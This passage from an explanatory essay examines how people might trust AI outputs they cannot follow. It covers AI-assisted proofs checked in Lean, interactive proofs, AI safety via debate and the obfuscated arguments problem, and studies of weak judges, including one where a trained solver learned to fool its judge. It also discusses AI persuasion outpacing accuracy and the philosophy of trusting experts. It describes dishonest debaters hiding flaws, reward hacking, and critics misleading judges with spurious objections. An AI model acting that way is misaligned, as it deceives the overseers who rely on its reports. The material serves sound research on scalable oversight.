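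Accounts of the Riemann proof also suggest that it combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. In his statement, which the blog thezvi quotes at length, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses multiplicity, which is roughly how many times a function equals zero at the same point. Mathematicians can detect multiplicity by differentiating, but they can't differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of operations called theta lifts, which number theorists already knew. Claude suggested that the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or a thousand links for the numbers up to a million.

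On a first look, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the proof drew on much of modern number theory and geometry. His colleague Filippo Nuccio said it seemed to contain nearly everything number theorists had produced in the past fifty years. No single reader is likely to know all of that, so understanding the proof may take a group, as finding the Higgs boson did. It is still possible that nobody will be able to follow some step, even if every concept in it is familiar, just as the child could not follow the forced checkmate.

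### Explaining takes longer than checking

Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and absorbing it into theory and teaching. According to Superinteressante, he thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot complete the other three by themselves. He also thinks machine-generated proofs can lack the "penumbra" of insight that people acquire while working on a problem. Someone who has spent months on failed approaches usually knows why they fail and which steps in the final proof matter. A reader who has only the finished code must work these things out separately.

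Rubinstein has started to explain the Riemann proof. With help from several AI models, he wrote a guide that had reached 265 pages by 22 November. A central step still depended on 13 hypotheses that the guide did not prove. A reader could therefore follow the guide's outline but not yet see why the whole argument works, even though the theorem had already passed every check.

In August, Alpöge had gone through the same stages with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They obtained a proof about fluid equations with the help of language models and verified it in Lean a week later. They then worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. Buckmaster thought the first AI-written version was horrendous, and he was still unhappy with the presentation when they published in September. Because the proof had passed the Lean check, they knew it was worth the effort, but the check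 gave them very little help in explaining it.

People sometimes verify human proofs, too, before they fully understand them. In Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Peter Scholze recalled that one of his own proofs was so complicated that he was not certain it was right. He asked Buzzard to help check it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Working with verified code can therefore help people understand a proof, because Lean immediately shows them when a simplification breaks something.

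Some mathematicians now use AI in a similar way. Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, asks a model for the new ideas and the general picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. If he can, he has good evidence that he has understood, even if the model's explanation was imperfect.

Even so, explanation may fall further and further behind proof. OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of results, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in August dozens of Claude agents proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems for Fermat's Last Theorem alone. If experts could understand any one of these results after three months of work, but AI systems produced a thousand a month, the experts would never understand most of them. Those results would be out of reach only in practice, but people would still have to get used to relying on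 mathematics that nobody understood.

### The four-colour theorem and Mochizuki's proof

Mathematicians first faced this problem on a large scale in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that nobody could survey the proof, meaning read through and check all of it. In his view, anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on a computer experiment, so mathematical knowledge had become partly empirical.

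Tymoczko's point also applies to the Riemann proof, which people believe because certain programs ran on certain computers and gave certain results. But Appel and Haken understood the strategy of their proof and could explain why checking those arrangements would be enough, while the computer did the part that people could not survey. Even the discoverer of the Riemann proof did not understand all of its strategy. The checking, however, is far more trustworthy than it was in 1976, when mathematicians had to rely on programs written specially for the problem.

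The four-colour theorem may also have less in it to understand. Later mathematicians reduced the number of arrangements to 633, but nobody has found a proof that avoids a long list of cases. Perhaps the theorem has no short explanation, as may be true of some chess endgames. The Riemann proof, by contrast, became much shorter in less than a week and seems to contain many ideas that mathematicians want to use elsewhere.

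A person can also produce an argument that nobody else understands, and without a formal check, others may be unable to settle whether it is correct. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, a major question about how addition relates to multiplication. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* describes his proof as more than 500 pages of new definitions and notation that nearly all mathematicians found impossible to understand. Years later, two mathematicians translated large parts of it into more familiar terms and pointed to what one of them called a "serious, unfixable gap". Mochizuki replied that they had not understood his work.

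An overseer could easily have the same argument with an AI system. She finds an apparent mistake, the system tells her she has misunderstood, and either of them could be right. If Mochizuki's proof were in Lean, Lean's kernel could settle whether the conjecture followed, although people might still argue about what the ideas meant. Lean's presentation includes his theory in a list of projects.

The mathematician Andrew Granville told Quanta Magazine that he thinks of a proof as a kind of agreement between an author and a community. He says proofs are best verified by many people looking at them from different perspectives, and he thinks authors with difficult new ideas should explain them as accessibly as possible. The Riemann case shows that a proof can now be verified before either happens. But a proof that people can read is not necessarily more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's announcement,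 the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a general form of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its posting, according to Torres, several people had used AI models to identify problems with it.

### Why "this plan is safe" is harder to check

A kernel could in principle also check claims about the electricity grid. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that formal verification has many uses outside research mathematics. For example, it can prove that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose under certain assumptions, or that an automated contract limits how much someone can lose. Cook thinks these problems are easier than formalising new mathematics.

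The engineers could use such proofs. They might ask for a proof that if any one line fails on a hot evening, the new settings will keep at least 98% of demand supplied. The proof would rely on a mathematical model of the grid and would apply only as far as that model was accurate. If the model assumed that every relay responds within a tenth of a second and an old relay took half a second, the proof would still be valid, but the settings might not prevent a blackout.

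Even if the model is perfect, the settings that cut off one district could satisfy the condition, because the district might use only 1.5% of the city's electricity. Every checker would accept the proof, and the engineers would understand exactly what it proved. They would still load settings they would have rejected had they known about the district. They could prevent this by adding a condition about each district, but only if they thought of it first. Other ways for a weak checker to test a much stronger system, such as interactive proofs, also need a precise claim to start from.

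The engineers might instead ask the system to write the definition of "safe". It could return forty pages of conditions covering districts, hospitals, old relays and more, with a proof that its settings met all of them. A kernel could check the proof in minutes, but the engineers would have to read the forty pages and decide whether the conditions included everything that they and the city's residents cared about. For the Riemann Hypothesis, specialists had only one line to vet, and mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what it was supposed to say.

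## Judging claims beyond one's understanding with the help of other AI systems

The engineers might learn more by questioning the system than by reading what it sends them. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. By the end, the verifier can be almost certain of a claim it could never have checked alone.

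### A proof made of questions

Suppose a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. If they were the same, the prover could list which point matches which, and the verifier could check the list. It is harder to show that they are different, because two networks of only 20 points have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible matchings, and every one of them has to fail. So the verifier tests the prover instead. One round goes like this:

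1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. She shuffles the labels on its points at random, redraws it and shows the drawing to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which network the drawing came from.
4. She compares the answer with her coin.

If the networks really are different, a powerful enough prover can work out where the drawing came from and will be right every time. If they are the same, the drawing could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A cheating prover survives one round with probability ½ and twenty rounds with probability

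$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about one in a million.

The verifier becomes more confident that the networks differ, but she couldn't tell a colleague how, because she only hears the results of her own coin tosses, which she already knew. Her record of the twenty rounds wouldn't convince anyone else, since she could have made it up.

Researchers later proved, in work that Adi Shamir completed, that interactive proofs exist for every problem in a very large class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the method turns the claim into algebra, so the claim must be precise, and the engineers still don't have a precise definition of "safe".

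### How debate works

Debate might make use of human judgement that nobody can express as a formula. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Developers train both systems to win, and a win for one is a loss for the other. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

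In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, in which each debater has picked the strongest reply available, and decides based on where it ends. She doesn't hear about other considerations, such as the beaches or the price of hotels.

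An honest debater needs to expose only one false step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She then has to give a figure for each half of the range. If she says 41,538 for the lower half and 36,961 for the upper, Bob replies that the upper figure is wrong, and she has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty splits she is left claiming that a single number, perhaps 777,777, is prime. The judge divides it by 7 and rules against Alice, having done some addition and tested one number instead of a million.

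To see how far this could go, we can replace the judge with any quick procedure $H$ that takes a question $q$ and a series of statements and returns 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

A debater can force a win if she has an opening statement and a further statement for whatever her opponent replies, and so on until the judge finds for her. With no debaters, the judge can settle only questions she can quickly work out herself. With a single adviser who makes one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once she has them. With two debaters, if the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, including counting exponentially many objects or finding the best move in a game of Go with a limit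 on its length.

This is the same class of problems that a single prover can handle, but the judge doesn't need secret coin flips or algebra. She only has to rule on the last disputed step, so in principle her ruling can be a human opinion. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because nobody expects real AI systems to play perfectly.

Debate could help the electricity company's engineers. A second AI system rewarded for changing their minds might bring up the district that would lose power, which they never thought to ask about. It could narrow the dispute to one relay that trips at 480 amps, on a line that would carry 510 on a hot evening, and the engineers could check both numbers.

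### Breaking questions into parts

Debate grew out of a proposal called amplification, in which people themselves break a question they can't answer into easier ones. An AI system answers those, and the people combine the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process on harder questions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes describes this as a tree, in which the system first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, then a person with a team of those imitations, then a person with a team of the new imitations. Summarising a book from summaries of its chapters is a simple case.

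The person has to know which smaller questions to ask, whereas in debate an opponent can find them. Suppose someone can compare any two holiday destinations but has a thousand to choose from. Finding the best one by comparing pairs takes a knockout tournament of ten rounds. In a debate, Alice names a destination and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so two statements may be enough.

### What the judge has to understand

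Debate leads to the truth only under several assumptions:

- The judge understands the final disputed step and rules on it correctly, even if she started out believing the opposite.
- The honest debater can find the false step.
- The debaters are about equally able, and each tries to win instead of cooperating with the other to fool the judge.
- Training gets both of them reasonably close to the best possible play.

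Even then, Buhl (2025) argues in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that developers could not rely on the system unless it stayed honest after training and people used it only where they could tolerate some errors.

A judge's limited understanding matters most when she can't follow the ideas being debated. Irving and colleagues imagine two AIs debating a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference. They agree that a certain "free functor" is a left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But one debater, Alice, denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the free functor's uniqueness follows from what Alice has accepted, and rule against her. The kernel of Lean, a proof assistant,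 checks proofs in much the same way.

Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy and don't claim that it settles the matter. The example works because the step is purely logical and doesn't depend on what the words mean. They point out that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, and that such concepts are hard to debate before a judge who lacks them. An argument might also depend on an unfamiliar way of weighing evidence, in which case the debater would first have to convince the judge that the method was sound.

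For example, the system might have discovered a new quantity that predicts whether a grid will recover from a fault, and called it "slack". Its opponent might say that a slack of 0.3 is too low. The engineers could check the arithmetic behind the 0.3, but they would have no idea whether 0.3 was enough, and that might be the whole dispute. The debaters could then argue about what slack is and why it matters. This might teach people the concept, but if they couldn't learn it, the debate would end on a step that no human could judge.

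### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail when the judge understands every step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people argued about physics problems before judges who knew little physics. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that must contain a mistake, although nobody can tell where. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

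One of their examples uses only elementary logic. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, $F$. It picks some statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle, then asserts both that $A$ is true and that if $A$ is true, so is $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of these assertions must be false. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one. A similar trick splits each assertion into two more, again using statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false, and the honest debater still can't tell which.

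If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that neither side can locate, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. She would have to check 500 to have an even chance. If she initially put the chance of such a flaw at 50%, finding ten correct steps should lower her estimate only to 49.7%.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a mistake, because some may be sound. An honest debater might give 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest opponent could insist that one of them is wrong without saying which. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater who trusts it and another who doesn't.

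Sometimes the honest debater could explain why the flaw is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano describe a debate about whether a huge number, RSA-2048, has any prime factors. A standard test shows that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. To say which half is wrong, the honest debater would have to know something about the factors, which nobody has found. But it could tell the judge that finding factors is notoriously difficult, so failing to find one proves very little. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think this case would defeat debate. But in the physics debates, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying, and the judges did not find it suspicious.

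Missing concepts are a large part of the reason. A physicist may be sure of an answer because she has concepts that make the argument short, and because hundreds of earlier problems have given her a feel for which approaches work. To convince a layperson who can't follow that argument, she has to give a much longer one in simpler terms, and she may be no better than her opponent at finding mistakes in it. Boolos's inference is an extreme case. Its proof takes a page with the right concept, but without that concept it is too long for any conceivable creature to write down. A judge who insisted on hearing only steps she already understood might be requiring a proof of that length.

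Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to check or that still hold despite a few mistakes. This excludes many important decisions. The earlier theorem applied much more widely because it assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in an argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

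*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents forms of debate that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in terms a person could judge. For example, a programmer would have to document how and why every line of code works, so that any reasonable objection already had an answer.

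Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the debates short. Their main change is that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one where she thinks he is wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
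4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger. Points are worth more in later rounds, so if Alice has told the truth throughout, she will eventually win back whatever a dishonest Bob gained earlier.

Suppose Alice splits a false argument into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each part has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again inside another ten parts, he will be off by about one point, and his error keeps shrinking with each further split. Alice wins almost nothing because she doesn't know where the flaw is either, whereas in an ordinary debate her ignorance would have protected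 her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably fault, using not much more computing than she does. In their proof, the computing Bob needs grows about eightfold with each extra part in a round, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. Three of the authors found and fixed a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

There is a price for honest provers. Bob can also defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it, so the method works only for arguments that a little doubt doesn't destroy. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then the conclusion must satisfy

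$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some fairly small number $\rho$. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Here $\rho$ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study creates at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to hold, $\rho$ is 1,000, and a chance of one in a thousand at each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

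Alice loses if her only argument for a true claim is fragile. This rule is cautious, but it excludes most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use estimates for the rest. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question her argument raises. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so it reassures the engineers less if they have one grid and one decision to make.

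The method still ends with a human judgement. The remaining problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include people's systematic mistakes and information that debaters could hide in the smaller claims. A concept the judge lacks is at least as serious a problem, because if she can't rule on slack, better estimates of how she would rule don't help. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the method with language models and applied it to questions with checkable answers about long texts. They present it as a study of misaligned incentives.

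### What happens when people and models judge debates

In most early experiments, the judge lacked information. Irving and colleagues used a small program to judge which handwritten digit a picture showed. The debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge chose correctly 88.9% of the time.

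Later researchers used written passages in much the same way. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, and compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models judge, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a similar result from training the debaters.

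When Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text in 2024, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. This is some reason to think the earlier gains came partly from showing the judge quotations from a text she had never read. Such quotations wouldn't help a judge who already had all the information but couldn't understand it.

Debate may also fail if the judge is much less capable than the debaters. In 2025, Engels and colleagues used Elo, the chess rating scale, to measure how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability widens. They tested debate, the game Mafia, a task involving hidden back doors in code, and a wargame. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but in all four games success fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Oversight would presumably be least likely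 to succeed with an AI system whose ideas people cannot comprehend, because the gap would be so wide.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 100 questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which knew more than the judges but had no text that was hidden from them. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between two statements before and after the debate, and 507 people took part across five experiments. The table shows how often the judges were right.

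| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but can't be relied on to help weaker AI models. The improvement for people was statistically significant, but 58% is not very impressive when guessing would give 50%. The exact percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and guessing could quite easily produce 58% in a group that small. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters hadn't discussed, but the rise there, from 51% to 58%, was not significant.

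In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate about code, logic and mathematics did better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Carro and colleagues cite a further condition from their work, that the debaters must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate therefore seems to work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not by too much.

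### Training a model with a critic

Debate was originally meant for training AI systems, but researchers have only recently used it to train highly capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In one version, a solver called Alice gave a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the other, a critic called Bob wrote a critique of the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share.

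Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse. With Bob, her accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is about 45% of what the correct answers would have added. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall afterwards, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to cheat faster, but an extra round of debate offset this.

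Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early trials his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, so the researchers limited him to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the work that he still wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. They accept this up to a point, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob. But they worry that a word limit could also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. If a critique needed a concept the judge lacked, 150 words would leave very little room to teach it.

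Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less encouraging result. Alice's accuracy improved, but Bob increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that this experiment used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting how long it could reason.

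### Missing information and missing concepts

None of these experiments seems to have tested whether debate works when the judge lacks a concept needed to understand the claim. Some judges lacked information, such as pixels of a handwritten digit or quotations from a hidden text. Carro and colleagues' judges didn't know whether supersonic airliners had ever carried passengers, but they knew what an airliner was. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems by itself, so it was almost certainly familiar with the ideas in them.

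The physics debates came closest to testing whether judges can assess claims beyond their understanding. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who did well on a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Many of them presumably lacked concepts that the debaters used all the time, and obfuscated arguments appeared in these debates. The result is not encouraging, though it comes from one setting, with human debaters and concepts that anybody can learn from a textbook.

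Some researchers hope that debate will give people understanding as well as correct verdicts. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman describes the aim that whenever people rely on an answer, they should fully understand why it is correct. The experiments measure only whether the judge picks the right answer or gives a useful reward. Like the verifier with her two networks, a judge could do either without being able to explain the answer or say when it would fail.

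It wouldn't be hard to design a better test. Researchers could choose questions that depend on a concept few people know, show the same debates to two groups of judges, and teach one group the concept beforehand. If both groups did equally well, debate could work without judges knowing the concept, at least for those questions. If only the taught group did well, the effort would be better spent on teaching. Researchers could also ask the judges to apply the winning argument to a new case, which would show whether they had understood it. But somebody has to know the right answers to mark the test, so it could only cover concepts that some people already understand.

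## When to rely on an output that nobody understands

By Friday, the electricity company's engineers may have a design they don't understand and a debate that ended on a concept they had never heard of, with no time to learn it. They still have to decide whether to load the settings. People face a milder version of this decision whenever they take advice from a doctor or a mechanic, and philosophers have asked when taking such advice is reasonable.

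### Believing experts one cannot follow

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could collect the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to collect it for all of them. He argues that they can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if she doesn't know what the expert's reasons are and couldn't follow them. Someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

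Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. He concludes that either people can know things they don't fully understand, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one person in it. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Buzzard says that some mathematics papers have twenty authors who each understand only their own part, and that this is fine.

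Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Each number in the physics paper presumably had a physicist who could defend it, but the chain for the grid design may end with the AI system. That could be enough if the system has good reasons, but the engineers would lack much of what normally makes it sensible to trust a physicist. Hardwig thinks bias and bad faith matter less among experts because they can test each other's arguments and will detect such problems. Humans can't test an AI system's arguments this way if they can't follow its ideas.

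### How a novice can choose an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree when she can't become an expert herself in time. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence.

A novice can use an expert's track record only if she can tell which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman points out that a claim people can't assess now may become easy to assess later. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. If someone's eclipse predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that this person knows something she doesn't,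 without learning any astronomy. Similarly, she can tell whether a repaired air conditioner cools the room without knowing which part needed replacing. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands.

People can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse without knowing how it was made, and they could check an AI system's predictions just as well. Engineers might not know how a system predicts tomorrow's demand for electricity, but they can read the meters tomorrow. This check requires people to understand what is being predicted, as everyone does with an eclipse. If the system claims that a "slack" of 0.3 is enough for the grid, and the engineers don't know what slack means, waiting will not help them. They would have to work out what the claim implies about something they do understand,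 such as how many minutes the voltage will take to recover after a fault, and test that. Some claims, such as the claim that a plan will not cause a disaster, can also be tested only when it is too late for the result to be useful.

Credentials are less helpful. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, since examiners award it when a student has mastered what they consider fundamental. Examiners cannot test an AI system this way on ideas that none of them understands.

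Interests are easier to investigate. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An engineer can ask who profits if she loads the settings, and what the system's developers rewarded during training. She might learn more about this than about a human expert's motives. But Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect. If every developer trains on human approval, every system she consults may have learned to seek it.

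### When a good argument is a poor sign

A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments may still notice how well each expert argues. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

Mathematicians used to be able to judge a proof partly by how well it was written. In Live Science's article, Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, who would emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". In his view, AI arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. AI systems have since produced many correct proofs, some of them horribly written. So the quality of the writing is no longer much evidence of whether a proof is right.

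*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest between AI systems and people at changing strangers' political opinions. The strongest human group consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

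The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI systems began almost at once and averaged 294 words. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

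These are correlations, and a change in someone's political opinion is not necessarily a mistake. The AI systems' effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, among the people the researchers could re-survey. But engineers who have to decide by Friday can't wait months for an argument's effect to fade. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims by AI models and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So if the engineers are unusually impressed by six hundred pages of reasons, that should not count for very much.

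### When agreement adds nothing

The engineers could ask several AI systems whether the settings are safe, and feel reassured if all of them say yes. Goldman shows why this might be a mistake. Let $H$ be the claim that the settings are safe, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for each of two systems saying so. After the engineers have heard from the first system, the second should multiply their odds on $H$ by

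$$\frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a design is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each system approves 90% of safe designs and 10% of unsafe ones. The first system's approval raises the odds that the design is safe to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second system makes its mistakes independently, its approval raises them to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. But if the second system is a copy that always gives the same answer as the first, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and adding more such copies would not change them. Even if the second system isn't an exact copy, its approval adds no evidence when it is just as likely to agree with the first system's mistaken approvals as with its correct ones.

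In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' agreement might sometimes provide evidence. If fifty hikers follow the same guide, each may have had a reason for choosing her. But a copy of an AI model did not choose which model to copy, so its agreement provides no such evidence.

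Most systems are only partly independent of one another, because developers at different companies train on much of the same human writing with similar methods. The earlier finding that language models' internal activity is most alike on hard problems doesn't show that they would give the same wrong answers, but it is a reason to be cautious. The engineers would learn more from checking the answer with a different method, such as a simulator that other people had built from the physics of power lines. They would also learn something from having another system look for objections the first one had missed.

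### What 3,000 successes show

Suppose the same system has designed settings for other cities, and that operators have checked 3,000 of its designs without finding a failure. If each design had a probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance of no failures would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 0.001$$

The operators can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have given them at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

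That is a good record, but perhaps not good enough for a grid. If one design in a thousand failed, a company that loaded a new design every day would expect a failure about every three years. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million successes.

The calculation also applies only to designs and conditions like those in the sample. If only two of the 3,000 designs had been in use on a hot evening with a line down, the same method would show only that the failure rate on such evenings is below about 78%. The calculation assumes, too, that the operators would have recognised any failure. If they would have noticed only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%, and the record provides no evidence about any kind of failure they could never have noticed. Finally, the record covers a particular version of the system,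 and when the developer releases a new one, it is hard to say how many of the old successes still count.

### Why success may not carry over to tasks nobody can check

Even a long record covers only answers that people could check, and the engineers want to rely on the system for answers they can't check. There is some reason for hope, because a system that has learned real electrical engineering to answer checkable questions will probably use it on other questions too, just as a good structural engineer applies the same knowledge when her client can't follow the calculation.

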